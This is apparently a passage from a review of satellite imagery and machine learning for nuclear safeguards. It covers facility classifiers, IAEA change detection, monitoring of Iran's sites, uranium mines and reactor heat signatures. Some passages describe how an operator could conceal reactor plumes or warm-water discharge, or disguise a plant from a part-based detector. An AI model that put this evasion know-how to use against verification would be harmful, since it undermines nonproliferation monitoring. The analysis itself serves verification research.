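A facility's appearance affected scores more than the choice of network did. Scores reached 77.6% for data centers but were between 27.5% and 46.2% for many types of energy facility. Guthrie and colleagues put all power plants in one class, so the test doesn't measure how well any network recognizes nuclear plants.

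Even so, search tools based on embeddings are easy to use. *EarthEmbeddingExplorer* (2026) describes a website where a user can search 248,719 Sentinel-2 image patches from around the world with text, a picture or a location. The tool lets users compare what different models return. It shows top-ranked examples and maps but does not measure recall for any kind of nuclear site.

Few-shot learning applies the same principle to very small sets. It gives a new image the label of the examples with the closest embeddings. Avalos needed fewer than ten images per type and judged the results much better than those of ordinary training. He warned, however, that testing still requires a decent number of images. With six available conversion plants, training on three would leave three for testing, so a single mistake would change the accuracy by 33 percentage points.

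### Altered and synthetic images

Like the missile group, Pritt and Chern enlarged their collection with altered copies. They turned each image into eight by mirroring it and rotating it in quarter turns. Shifting the images or adding 45-degree rotations did not help.

Generated pictures could provide more variety than altered copies of existing ones. Elliott and colleagues planned to use a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces pictures, a second scores how real they look, and training improves both. They had not yet tested whether the generated pictures helped their classifier.

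Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*, adapted Stable Diffusion, a public program that makes pictures from text. They trained it further on 202 images of 185 nuclear power plants, and separately on variations of one image of the German plant Neckarwestheim. The program could then make pictures of the German plant in winter or in a desert. The results were hard to judge. On a standard score for quality and variety, the real images got 3.1 and one set of synthetic images got 4.1, which reflects the limits of the score more than the quality of the pictures. In a separate test with ordinary American scenes, people judged 57% of the best synthetic images and 75% of the real ones to be real.

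Neither group has shown that synthetic images improve a nuclear detector, and an image can look real to a person without being useful for training. Images generated from known plants also resemble those plants. The 2024 paper *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* instead proposes images of invented sites for verification exercises, with the designer controlling the season, resolution and revisit time. The designer could invent a plant unlike any that exists, but would have to guess how a state might hide one.

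### Recognizing a site by its parts

Training examples of parts are easier to collect than examples of whole plants. Cooling towers, for instance, are plentiful because they stand in many cities. Checking for parts had already removed most of the false alarms in the missile search. Idaho National Laboratory also set out to recognize components, and its *Automated Infrastructure and Dependency Detection via Satellite Imagery and Dependency Profiles* gives the transformer at a substation as an example.

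The most detailed test on nuclear plants needs no training images at all. Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, used a general-purpose AI model that accepts both images and text. A language model first wrote descriptions of the parts to expect at each type of facility, including how to tell them from look-alikes. For each part, the image model then answered whether it was visible, and the group used the probability of "yes" as the part's score. The software asked once about the whole image, which covers about 4 km², and once about a close-up. To choose the close-up, the model repeatedly picked the quarter of the image most likely to contain the part. The two answers combine as

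part score = 0.75 × whole-image score + 0.25 × close-up score,

and the facility type with the highest average over its parts wins.

The test set contained 800 nuclear plants, coal plants, refineries, gas terminals, steelworks and sewage plants in India, the United States and China. The open model Gemma 4 had an average F1 score of 70.4% when given only the names of the facility types, and asking it about parts raised the score to 80.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from asking about parts in the whole image, which scored 78.6% on its own. Close-ups alone scored 55.1%, so much of the information is in the surroundings and the layout. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 90.1% to 95.7%.

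These results weaken the claim that a network needs hundreds of reactor images, but they also suggest that it may do worse in unfamiliar places. Mondal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the part scores. It reached 84.5% when tested in the country that supplied its training images, but only 68.2% when trained on two countries and tested in the third.

The method is also vulnerable to disguise. Mondal and colleagues took 15 images of nuclear plants and digitally erased three parts one after another, starting with the turbine hall. The score for "nuclear plant" fell by 0.07, then 0.22, then 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. An explainable method should respond this way, but the score would also fall if a builder left out or covered those parts. An analyst can respond by rewriting the descriptions. In a test on 100 brick kilns that had switched to a newer design, adding the new design's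 features to the text raised their average score from 0.34 to 0.73 without retraining. For a centrifuge plant, however, the analyst would first need to name a part that ordinary factories lack.

### Finding a plant that nobody has listed

All of these accuracy figures come from images of already identified sites. The test images were new to the software, but the sites came from the same lists as those in the training images and belonged to the same few categories. An undeclared facility differs in both respects, and the software would have to find it within a whole region. Because such facilities are so rare, the work involved in a search would depend largely on the false-positive rate, which none of the nuclear studies measured by scanning a region.

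No such system has found a previously unknown nuclear facility in any published case. Elliott and colleagues mention satellite finds at Natanz in Iran and Tuwaitha in Iraq, but both came from people studying the images by eye. The missile search came closer, since its network flagged two batteries missing from the public list, although the students also found them.

Old images would allow a stricter test. Developers could train a network only on facilities that were publicly known in 2001, run it on images of Iran from that year, and count how many other places it ranks above Natanz, which became public in 2002. This would measure both how likely the network is to find a site and how much work finding it would take. Natanz would be a hard case because its centrifuge halls are underground and the most revealing images were taken during construction, while the pits were still open.

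## How the IAEA flags new buildings at nuclear sites

Most of the IAEA's imagery work concerns places it already knows about. States tell the agency where their nuclear sites are and what buildings are on them, and analysts check the images for anything that doesn't match. This is easier than searching for unlisted plants, because the analysts know where to look and what they should see.

### Declarations, images and requests for access

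At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A safeguards agreement requires a state to account for its nuclear material and describe the design of its facilities. The deadline for that description depends on which version of Code 3.1, a clause in the technical annexes, applies. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) quotes both versions. The table shows what an image could reveal under each rule.

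| Rule | What the state must report | What an image could contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Code 3.1, original version | The design of a new facility, normally at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives | Little during construction, because the report may not be due yet |
| Code 3.1, modified version | The design, as soon as the state decides to build | Any unreported building site for a nuclear facility |
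| Additional Protocol | Every building on a nuclear site and its use, plus other fuel-cycle locations such as mines | A building missing from the list |

IAEA analysts check a state's declaration against inspection results, samples, trade data and commercial satellite images. The agency buys the images, so it doesn't need the state's consent to get them. If a building doesn't match the declaration, the agency can request an explanation or a visit. An Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to more places than the basic safeguards agreement does. If a state doesn't cooperate, the IAEA's Board of Governors can find it in breach of its obligations, as it did with Iran on June 12, 2025, over undeclared material and activities at several locations.

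The agency checks some states more closely than others. It uses a model secret plant that outside experts helped define to estimate how long a state would need to produce weapons material by each possible route. It does the most checks on routes that are quick or involve enrichment or reprocessing. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the current version of this method to 45 states.

In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. *Applying Safeguards to Floating Nuclear Power Plants via Commercial Satellite Imagery* notes that the agency can also work from its headquarters, using very sharp optical images, somewhat coarser optical images and radar images. It also streams images online and buys from satellites with short revisit times. The section of the agency's 2025 report on these services doesn't say how many images it uses. Software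 would help because Sentinel-2 passes over most places about every five days, so checking 1,300 locations after every pass would mean looking at about 95,000 images a year.

### A building detector for safeguards

In 2022 Amy Larson and Marc Laffite of the IAEA presented a system meant to do the first round of this checking. *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery* describes a network that outlines buildings and other structures so that they can be compared with a state's declaration.

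Images of cities contain few domes, round tanks or very long process halls like those at nuclear sites, so detectors trained on these images may outline only part of a hall or miss the tanks altogether.

Larson and Laffite trained their network on public collections of medium-resolution images from satellites that pass over the same places often. Such images make regular checks of many sites affordable, but at this resolution a small workshop covers only a few pixels. They also studied whether extra spectral bands improve the results. Plants reflect near-infrared light strongly, so a near-infrared band can help distinguish a dark green field from a dark roof.

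The network can assign each pixel to one of several classes, such as building, road or water. Separate classes help analysts because a new road or pond may be an early sign of construction. They also force the network to learn to distinguish a roof from a paved yard of the same color.

Turning such outlines into a list of changes takes a few simple steps. Suppose that B₁ is the set of pixels labeled as building on the first date and B₂ the set on the second date. Then

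new construction = pixels in B₂ but not in B₁,

and demolition is the reverse. Software joins neighboring changed pixels into patches, discards very small patches, and lists the position and area of the rest. The minimum size matters because two images rarely line up exactly. If the second image is off by one 10 m pixel, a hall 200 m long and 100 m wide appears to gain a strip of 1,000 or 2,000 m² along one side, as much as a real workshop would add.

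For safeguards, Larson and Laffite compare the outlines with the state's declaration. Unlike comparing only the two latest images, this means the software can still flag a new building in April if the network missed it in March, because the building is still absent from the declaration. However, if the network missed the building because of an unusual roof, it may miss it every time.

The abstract gives no accuracy figure to support its claim that preliminary screening "can greatly improve the workflow of image analysts." The benefit would depend on how often the software raises false alarms. Suppose it checks 1,300 sites once a month, 2% of them have an undeclared new structure, and it detects 90% of those (its recall) but wrongly flags 5% of the unchanged sites. It would flag about 23 of the 26 changed sites and 64 unchanged ones, so 27% of the flagged sites would have a new structure (its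 precision). An analyst would review 87 sites instead of 1,300.

The analyst then opens a sharper image of each flagged site to check whether the structure is real and what it might be. Most new buildings at nuclear sites are presumably offices, storage buildings and parking garages that the state will declare in its next update. The software can't tell these from buildings with a nuclear purpose, and it can't detect new equipment inside an existing building.

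*Combined U-Net and LSTM approach to detect safeguards-relevant changes in Sentinel-2 images* proposes a similar system, with a second network that tracks a site across a series of images. But its building detector was trained on INRIA, a dataset of aerial photographs of towns and cities, so it may have the same weakness that Larson and Laffite set out to fix.

### Whether the IAEA uses it

The agency's public statements don't show that the building detector is in routine use. The satellite imagery passage in the 2025 safeguards report covers streaming, radar and frequent images, but doesn't mention automatic building detection. In October 2025 the IAEA (2025) told the United Nations that it was still developing AI applications for safeguards. Its 2026 reports on Iran attribute their findings simply to the analysis of commercial satellite images. Analysts may still use the detector internally,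 since much safeguards work is confidential.

The IAEA has said more about using deep learning on images from surveillance cameras inside nuclear facilities than on satellite images. By mid-2025 it had authorized software that reviews the camera images for use at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency says the software substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on review. Camera images are easier to analyze because each camera shows the same scene from the same angle all year, and inspectors know which objects should move through it. Satellite images of the same site vary with the season, the sun and the viewing angle.

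Staffing and money may also have slowed the work on satellite images. Larson worked in the imagery section as a technical expert from the United States and has since moved to a company, according to SatSummit's *Amy Larson* (2024). The IAEA's regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while new capabilities depend heavily on extra money and expertise from member states and other partners, according to the agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. A tool built with outside expertise needs someone to maintain and retrain it after the expert leaves.

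### Frequent images with automatic alerts

A monthly check is enough to notice a new building, which takes months to go up, but it can miss deliveries, shift changes and hurried clean-ups before an inspection, which are over in hours. In 2018 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and the satellite company BlackSky proposed to catch these short events by buying many cheap images of the same site. The US National Nuclear Security Administration funded the project, which Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues describe in *Detection via Persistence*.

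Large commercial satellites then delivered about one image a week of a given site, taken at roughly the same time of day. BlackSky planned to have 20 small satellites by 2020, giving up to 30 chances a day to photograph a site, and to charge at most $400 for an image with 1 m pixels. Software would compare the images and alert an analyst to changes. A second program would scan news reports for events at the same place, such as a visit by officials or a change in the construction schedule.

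The plan had three yearly phases. The first was a trial at an industrial plant under construction, which stood in for a nuclear site. BlackSky had only a prototype in orbit, so it ordered 33 images from seven other suppliers between May 15 and 29, 2018. They delivered 26, or 79%, although the paper gives 83%. This came to about two images a day, including six within 25 hours. The partners aimed for 4 to 10 chances a day to take an image in the second phase and 10 to 20 in the third, which was also to include a comparison of costs and benefits.

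Images arrived an average of 45 hours after the satellite took them. Alerts based on them would have come soon enough to flag a new building but too late to catch a convoy of trucks.

Analysts could follow buses through the day to see where workers arrived and left, and a rise in their number could point to more activity at the site. The change-detection program also picked up movements of vehicles, equipment and earth. But there were thousands of changes across fewer than 50 images, and the team analyzed only a fraction of those changes. Images from different satellites also differed in sharpness, light and viewing angle, which software can wrongly flag as change. More frequent images would add to these problems unless the software could first discard the parked cars and shadows.

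Cost also limits how often sites can be imaged. At $400 an image, two images a day would cost $292,000 a year for one site and about $380 million for all 1,300 locations. One image a week would cost about $21,000 a year per site. Frequent imaging therefore makes much more sense for a few sites during a crisis than for watching every declared facility.

The IAEA has since adopted part of the idea. By 2025 it was using satellites that revisit sites often and could pick images directly from a supplier's online catalog. Its report doesn't name the suppliers or mention automatic alerts about changes in satellite images, so the Sandia project's influence is unclear.

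### Iran since June 2025

Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected nuclear sites in Iran almost daily. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors. They later returned to the undamaged facilities, but Iran kept them out of the damaged ones. A second American and Israeli campaign began on February 28, 2026, and the agency again stopped its inspections. By November 2026, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The agency has had to rely on commercial satellite images for much of what happened at the other sites.

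Damage above ground was the easiest to establish. On March 3, 2026, the IAEA saw in images that the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant at Natanz were damaged. Iran first reported an attack on the site nine days later. On March 29, images confirmed severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab, which Iran had reported attacked two days earlier. They also showed a damaged structure about 350 m from the Bushehr reactor.

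Satellite images are less useful for judging damage below ground. SynMax's *Satellite Observations of Infrastructure Change* (2025) described images with 3 m pixels taken after the American strikes in 2025, in which several buildings at Isfahan had clearly been destroyed. At Fordow, where the centrifuges are inside a mountain, the company could see where the bombs had entered but hardly any other damage. An intact surface there is little evidence of the centrifuges' condition. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, stated that its product indicates the extent of change and does not assess actual damage.

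Images from January 24 and 29, 2026, also showed work at the tunnels of Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reported in *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) that Iran was burying two tunnel entrances with soil and had put a new roof on the steel frame of a destroyed building. The Institute saw indications that the building had been used to make centrifuges but couldn't tell why Iran had covered it.

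The IAEA usually requests access when it observes something it cannot explain. After noticing regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnel complex at Isfahan, it wrote to Iran on February 6, asking to inspect the tunnels and the uranium in them. Iran replied the same day that normal safeguards were untenable under the circumstances. The trucks could have been bringing soil, there for tunnel repairs, or taking uranium away. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) also mentions activity at Natanz and Fordow, and states that the agency could not confirm its nature or purpose without access.

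#### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimated that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The agency aims to check such material every month. In June 2026, it wrote that it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. On November 18, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that it still could not say where the material was or what had happened to it.

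Better images would not solve this. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the 440.9 kg of uranium would fill about 130 liters, less than a bathtub holds. The containers take up more space, but a few ordinary trucks could carry them. A truck could load and leave between images even if there were two a day, and clouds or darkness would hide it from an optical satellite. If frequent images showed that the soil covering an entrance was undisturbed, removal through that entrance would be less likely, but the images would not show how much uranium was inside when Iran closed it.

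The IAEA has also been unable to locate an entire enrichment plant from satellite images. Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the attacks began. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency stated in a confidential report of November 13, 2026, that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

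#### A new site between Isfahan and Natanz

New construction is easier to follow, even when nobody knows what it is for. On November 25, 2026, the Institute published images of a tunnel complex near Behjatabad, 62 km from Isfahan and equally far from Pickaxe Mountain, another tunnel site close to Natanz. Sentinel-2 images made it possible to reconstruct the work step by step, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported:

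| Date | First visible sign |
|---|---|
| December 7–12, 2025 | Cleared ground at the future entrance and administrative area |
| January 11, 2026 | A road toward the tunnel area |
| April 3 | Work at the eastern tunnels |
| April 28 | Heaps of excavated rock |
| June 12 | The western tunnel area taking shape |
| November 24 (Vantor image) | A security barrier around the outer edge |

Sentinel-2's free 10 m images were enough to date the start of work to within five days. The purpose of the work is much less certain. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) lists at least four working tunnel entrances, checkpoints and what looks like a store for explosives in the November image. The layout resembles that of Iranian missile bases. The Institute thinks the site could have a military use, such as missiles, but doesn't rule out a nuclear one.

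The Institute published its findings more than 11 months after the ground was first cleared at Behjatabad. It credited the discovery to a user of the social network X, according to The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026). A building detector that checks declared nuclear sites would have missed Behjatabad because it was not a declared site. Only a search for construction across the whole region could have flagged it.

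#### How much of the analysis was automated

None of these published accounts describes a discovery made by software. People appear to have interpreted the tunnel entrances, the new roof and the stages of work at Behjatabad. Software could have flagged several of these changes, especially the clearing of ground, but it would not have shown what the structures were for or what was inside them, which were the most important questions.

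Iran's case also shows a weakness in comparing buildings with declarations. Iran stopped applying both the modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and has not updated its Additional Protocol declarations since. Software that used the old declarations would flag every later building on a declared site, whether it was a canteen or a centrifuge workshop, and the agency would have no current declaration to tell them apart.

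Access to images also became less certain. In April 2026 CGTN (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Vantor had restricted images of parts of the Middle East. In July the European Union began delaying Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for part of the Sea of Oman by 24 hours at the request of the United States, according to Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* (2026). A day's delay hardly matters for tracking construction, but if it covered Isfahan, trucks at a tunnel entrance could have left before an analyst saw the image.

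## Telling whether a uranium mine or reactor is working

A building detector can show that a mill or reactor exists, but its outline is the same whether it is running or closed. To tell whether a site is working, analysts look for the waste or heat it produces. A mine piles up waste rock, and a mill fills ponds with tailings, the ground ore left after it extracts the uranium. A reactor's heat appears as vapor above cooling towers or as warm water where its cooling system empties into a river or lake.

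These signs matter most where inspectors can't go. The IAEA last visited Pyongsan, the site of North Korea's only confirmed working uranium mill, in 1992.

### Waste at uranium mines

*Eyes on U* (Liu, Rodgers and colleagues, 2019) reviewed which sensors can show that a uranium mine is active. Ordinary optical images show growing pits, waste heaps and tailings ponds. Thermal images can show that fresh waste is warmer than the pond around it, or that ore crushers are running. Near-infrared images helped at Pyongsan in North Korea, where part of a lake looked green. Algae would have appeared red in near-infrared, as the surrounding farmland did, but the patch stayed green, so the group concluded that it was very probably chemical runoff from the mill. Earlier papers in the series, by the same group at the Middlebury Institute in California, covered mines in China, North Korea, India and Pakistan.

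Each sensor can also mislead. Copper mines look much like uranium mines in optical images, although most copper mills have a large electrolysis plant that uranium mills rarely need. Near Fuzhou in China, a south-facing hillside looked like a hot spot in a thermal image because the sun had warmed it. The group also tried to find a spectral fingerprint of uranium ore in hyperspectral images with 30 m pixels, but failed because the ore contains too little uranium.

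Some mines leave hardly any waste to watch because they use in-situ leaching, in which workers pump a solvent into the ore underground and pump the dissolved uranium back up. Pakistan's three working mines use this method. In *Monitoring Uranium Mining and Milling in India and Pakistan*, Hanham, Liu and colleagues (2018) could see the processing plant at one of them, Qabul Khel, but saw no obvious signs of the wells. They also saw apparent activity at a Pakistani mill that officials had described as closed.

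*Eyes on U* discusses change-detection software but reports no trial of it at a mine. Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* describes a trial by the same center at a Saudi missile site. A standard change-detection program compared Landsat images from April 2013 and November 2014 and marked only differences in shadows. The analysts then used another program, ENVI, to sort the pixels of the first image into 30 groups by their brightness in each spectral band. One group captured most of the buildings and some disturbed earth. In the second image, that group covered much more ground, which matched a real expansion of the site. The article promotes ENVI, and the analysts had already known about the construction since 2018.

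In *Assessing Uranium Ore Processing Activities Using Satellite Imagery at Pyongsan* (2021), Park, McNulty and colleagues ran a land-use program from the company Orbital Insight on images of a uranium mine. The images had 1.5 m pixels and were all taken between March and May of each year from 2017 to 2020, which limits seasonal differences in vegetation. The software cut the analysis from tens of hours to less than one, according to Defense One's *North Korean Uranium Mining Picked Up From 2017 to 2020* (2021). Forest and grassland shrank by 20%, while the area the program labeled "others" nearly quadrupled, probably because the mine and its waste heaps had grown. But "others" covers everything the program can't classify, and Park and colleagues warn that vegetation can disappear for reasons unrelated to mining.

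### From waste to tonnes of uranium

A growing waste heap is good evidence that a mine is working but poor evidence of how much uranium it produces. 38 North's *Pyongsan Uranium Mines* (2023) reports that one waste heap grew 115 m longer between April 2020 and April 2021, but its volume and the amount of uranium extracted were unknown. The ratio of waste rock to ore depends on the shape and depth of the deposit, which satellite images don't show. Tailings come from the mill, so they are more closely related to uranium output. But 38 North's *North Korea's Uranium Mining and Milling Operations Continue at Pyongsan* (2018) notes that the ore being milled could be newly mined, stockpiled or from another mine.

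In *Estimation Of Uranium Production In North Korea Through Satellite Image Analysis*, Chung, Ju and colleagues (2021) estimated uranium production from the tailings ponds at Pyongsan. They measured the ponds' contaminated area and multiplied it by an assumed depth, taken from statistics on Korean lakes and reservoirs, to get the volume. They then assumed that the ore contained between 0.15% and 0.9% uranium. Their estimates ranged from 7 to 497 tonnes of uranium oxide, a factor of 71. The ore grade accounts for a factor of six, so the other assumptions, presumably mainly the depth, must account for the remaining factor of about 12.

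The Middlebury group estimated a mill's capacity from its equipment instead. Hanham, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Uranium Mining and Milling in China and North Korea*, used a formula from the 2015 paper by Sundaresan and colleagues. Its inputs are the ore grade and the number and size of the round settling tanks that separate the uranium solution from the leached ore. For tanks of one size, the published estimates fit

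P ≈ k × N^0.96 × G^0.46,

where P is the yearly output, N the number of tanks, G the ore grade and k a constant. Output thus rises almost in proportion to the number of tanks but only with about the square root of the grade.

At Fuzhou, the formula gave 249 tonnes of uranium a year, 29% less than the 350 China had declared. Hanham and colleagues considered this reasonably close, but they couldn't see any tanks at the site and assumed there were four of typical size. Assuming six would have made the estimate 5% too high, so the comparison is a weak test of the formula's accuracy.

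For Pyongsan, the group assumed two to four tanks and took its ore grades from a defector (0.8%) and a 1979 Hungarian telegram (0.26%). The estimates ranged from 273 to 886 tonnes a year. Park and colleagues argue from the local geology that the ore contains only 0.01% to 0.03% uranium. They put the mill's capacity at 750 to 1,200 tonnes of ore a day. At the top rate for 300 days a year, with 0.03% ore and a 20% loss in processing, that gives

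360,000 × 0.0003 × 0.8 ≈ 86 tonnes of uranium a year,

which they round to 90. At the same grade, the Middlebury formula with two tanks would give about 100 tonnes. The two methods therefore roughly agree, and most of the dispute is about the ore grade, which nobody can read from these images.

These figures all measure capacity. Park and colleagues think Pyongsan's actual output is much lower, because the tailings pile is too small for a mill running at full rate. Even so, 90 tonnes would be enough to refuel the older reactor at Yongbyon, which needs 50 tonnes per load, and to make about 100 kg of highly enriched uranium from the rest.

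### Vapor and warm water at reactors

In *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) asked whether outsiders could use waste heat to confirm that a country had shut down its production reactors and gaseous diffusion plants.

In most cooling towers, hot water drips through rising air, and some of it evaporates. The air leaves the tower nearly saturated with moisture, mixes with cooler air and forms a visible cloud. The cloud disappears when the surrounding air has diluted it by a factor of

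R = (Tₒ − Tᵢ) / (T꜀ − Tᵢ),

where Tₒ is the temperature of the air leaving the tower, Tᵢ that of the surrounding air, and T꜀ the temperature at which the mixture is only just saturated. The drier the surrounding air, the less dilution this takes. The table gives the plume lengths that Zhang and von Hippel calculated for the large towers at Seversk in Siberia when the air is at 20°C.

| Humidity | Strongly mixing air (sunny afternoon) | Intermediate | Very stable air (after a clear night) |
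|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 m | 200 m | 500 m |
| 50% | 20 m | 80 m | 200 m |

The tower openings at Seversk are about 30 m across, so even a short plume covers many 1 m pixels. A CORONA image from September 1971, about as sharp as a commercial image with 1 m pixels, shows vapor in several of the openings. At the diffusion plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, plumes were visible even with 30 m pixels. An image every few days is enough to monitor a reactor, because fuel has to stay in it for at least several weeks to build up a useful amount of plutonium.

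The absence of vapor is harder to interpret, but comparing the site with a nearby plant can help. In an image of China's Lanzhou diffusion plant from February 5, 2000, the cooling towers had no plumes, while a coal-fired plant nearby did. Since both plants were in the same weather, Zhang and von Hippel could conclude with some confidence that the diffusion plant was not operating.

Reactors without cooling towers often discharge warm water, which thermal sensors can detect. Landsat images of Lake Kyzyltash, beside the Russian nuclear complex at Ozersk, show a plume up to 10°C warmer than the rest of the lake in 1987 and up to 15°C warmer in 1993. The five plutonium reactors there had closed by the end of 1990, so the later plume presumably came from reactors making tritium, another ingredient of nuclear weapons. Warm water can therefore show that some reactor is running without showing what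 it makes.

#### Reactors that could escape notice

Israel's Dimona reactor is a difficult case because it is small, at an estimated 70 megawatts of heat, and the dry desert air can keep a vapor plume from forming. An operator could also remove the plume by blending outside air into the cooling tower, although this usually makes the tower much less effective.

A reactor's warm water is easier to hide in a large river. A reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of heat can discharge 16 m³ of water per second that is 15°C warmer than the river. To bring the difference below 0.2°C, the limit of the most sensitive sensor that Zhang and von Hippel considered, the operator would have to mix the discharge with about 1,200 m³ of river water per second, for example by releasing it through a long perforated pipe on the riverbed. A 30-megawatt reactor, which can make roughly enough plutonium for one bomb a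 year, would need only about 36 m³ per second. Yongbyon's older reactor is in this size class, since it can make about 6 kg of plutonium a year.

### Training software to recognize plumes

Coal-fired power stations use the same types of cooling as nuclear reactors, and many publish hourly records of their output. Developers can use those records to label thousands of satellite images reliably, which they can't do for suspected nuclear plants. In 2020, Couture, O'Connor and colleagues used such records to train networks to tell from a single image whether a plant was on, in *Towards Tracking the Emissions of Every Power Plant on the Planet*. The work was part of Climate TRACE, a project to track greenhouse gas emissions worldwide.

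The group used Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 images of 163 large coal plants in the United States, Europe and Australia, 127 with cooling towers and 36 that discharge warm water. It tested each network only on plants that were not in that network's training data. One network received an image of the whole site, a square 1.5 km on a side. Another received only small patches that people had marked around cooling towers, smokestacks and water outlets. Both also received the temperature and dew point.

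The plants were on in 82% of the images, so a program that always answered "on" would be right 82% of the time. The group therefore used mean average precision over "on" and "off". Random guessing scores about 50% on this measure. For plants with cooling towers, the patch network scored 81.3% on Sentinel-2 images, compared with 68.1% for the network given the whole site. On the coarser Landsat images, the patch network scored 75.6%. For plants that discharge warm water, no method scored above 62.7%, partly because there were fewer such plants to train on.

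These scores are useful for estimating emissions, where errors in single images can partly cancel out over a month. By 2020 the group had a prototype that combined its predictions into estimates of power generation and carbon dioxide emissions. Errors matter more when checking whether a reactor has shut down, and the most common ones would make a running reactor look shut down. On hot or dry days, the networks often classified running plants as off because no vapor was visible. The coal plants were also much larger than Dimona, with capacities above 500 megawatts of electricity.

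More images help, within limits. If a running plant shows a plume in 60% of clear images, the chance of seeing no plume in ten clear images is about 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the images are independent, which they wouldn't be during a long dry season or at a desert site.

*Inferring the Operational Status of Nuclear Facilities with Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Gastelum and Shead, describes a network trained specifically for nuclear safeguards. The network identified cooling towers and steam plumes with over 90% accuracy, but in photographs taken from the ground. Such photographs could supplement satellite images where people near a plant post them online.

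#### Cold, wind and cloud

Cold air holds little moisture, so plumes are longer and denser in winter, but white vapor is hard to see against snow. Infrared bands at somewhat longer wavelengths can separate the two because snow looks dark in them and vapor bright. Wind disperses plumes and cools roofs. The Portsmouth roofs stood out in a thermal image from March 1994 but were much fainter in one from February 1991, probably because of a stiff breeze. Thick cloud blocks both optical and thermal sensors, and even cloud too thin to see can shift the temperatures they record.

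### Why centrifuge plants show so little

Centrifuges use roughly a tenth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion does for the same amount of enrichment. The table uses figures from Zhang and von Hippel. A separative work unit is the standard measure of enrichment effort.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per separative work unit | 2,300–3,000 kWh | 100–300 kWh |
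| Average power to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year | about 1,500 kW | about 60–180 kW |
| Heat per square meter of building | about 2,600 W (Portsmouth) | 150–460 W (Almelo, Netherlands) |

A centrifuge hall uses only a few times as much power per square meter as an ordinary American office building, which uses about 70 W. Rooftop radiators can release the resulting heat. Landsat images from July 1992 showed no convincing sign of heat at the Almelo plant or its German sister plant at Gronau.

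Small plants are harder still, because a thermal pixel averages the roof with the ground around it. If the roof covers a fraction f of the pixel and is ΔT warmer than the ground, the pixel appears warmer by only

f × ΔT.

Zhang and von Hippel estimated that the centrifuges at Kahuta in Pakistan would fit into 650 to 1,100 m², less than a tenth of the area of a 120 m Landsat pixel. Even under the best assumptions, Landsat could detect the roof only if it were 6.5°C warmer than the ground. ASTER, an instrument launched in 1999, has 90 m pixels and higher sensitivity, so it could in principle detect a difference of 1.5 to 2.5°C. But a roof that emits heat 1.3% more efficiently than the ground looks about 1°C warmer even when both are at the same temperature, so ordinary differences between building materials could produce the same signal.

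Coarse pixels also limited a 2016 thermal study of Yongbyon, according to Liu and colleagues. A small centrifuge plant may be able to stop and restart between satellite passes, so even a sharp thermal image would show only whether it was running when the image was taken.

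## China's missile silo fields, found by people in 2021

Few other things look like a field of missile silos under construction, whereas a centrifuge plant can look like an ordinary factory. In the summer of 2021, researchers announced three such silo fields in the deserts of northern China, with room for about 320 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Until then, China had operated about 20 silos. The people who found the first two fields described how they did it, and neither account mentions detection software.

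### From a television clip to three silo fields

Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, traces the search back to a clip of a military exercise on Chinese state television. His colleague Hans Kristensen at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, matched the clip to satellite images. This led him to a training area of about 1,000 km² at Jilantai in Inner Mongolia, where China was building about a dozen silos under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes kept out the desert weather and hid the work from satellites. Analysts learned what the domes were for because parts of a silo lay outside one of them.

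Decker Eveleth, then an undergraduate at Reed College according to Core Memory, found the same domes near Yumen in Gansu province. He had earlier worked with Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute on a list of China's missile units. In *Chinese ICBM Silos* (2021), Lewis and Eveleth counted 120 construction sites, each about 3 km from its nearest neighbor. Some images showed a round pit before a dome covered it. Trenches, presumably for cables, linked groups of ten silos to what may be underground launch control centers.

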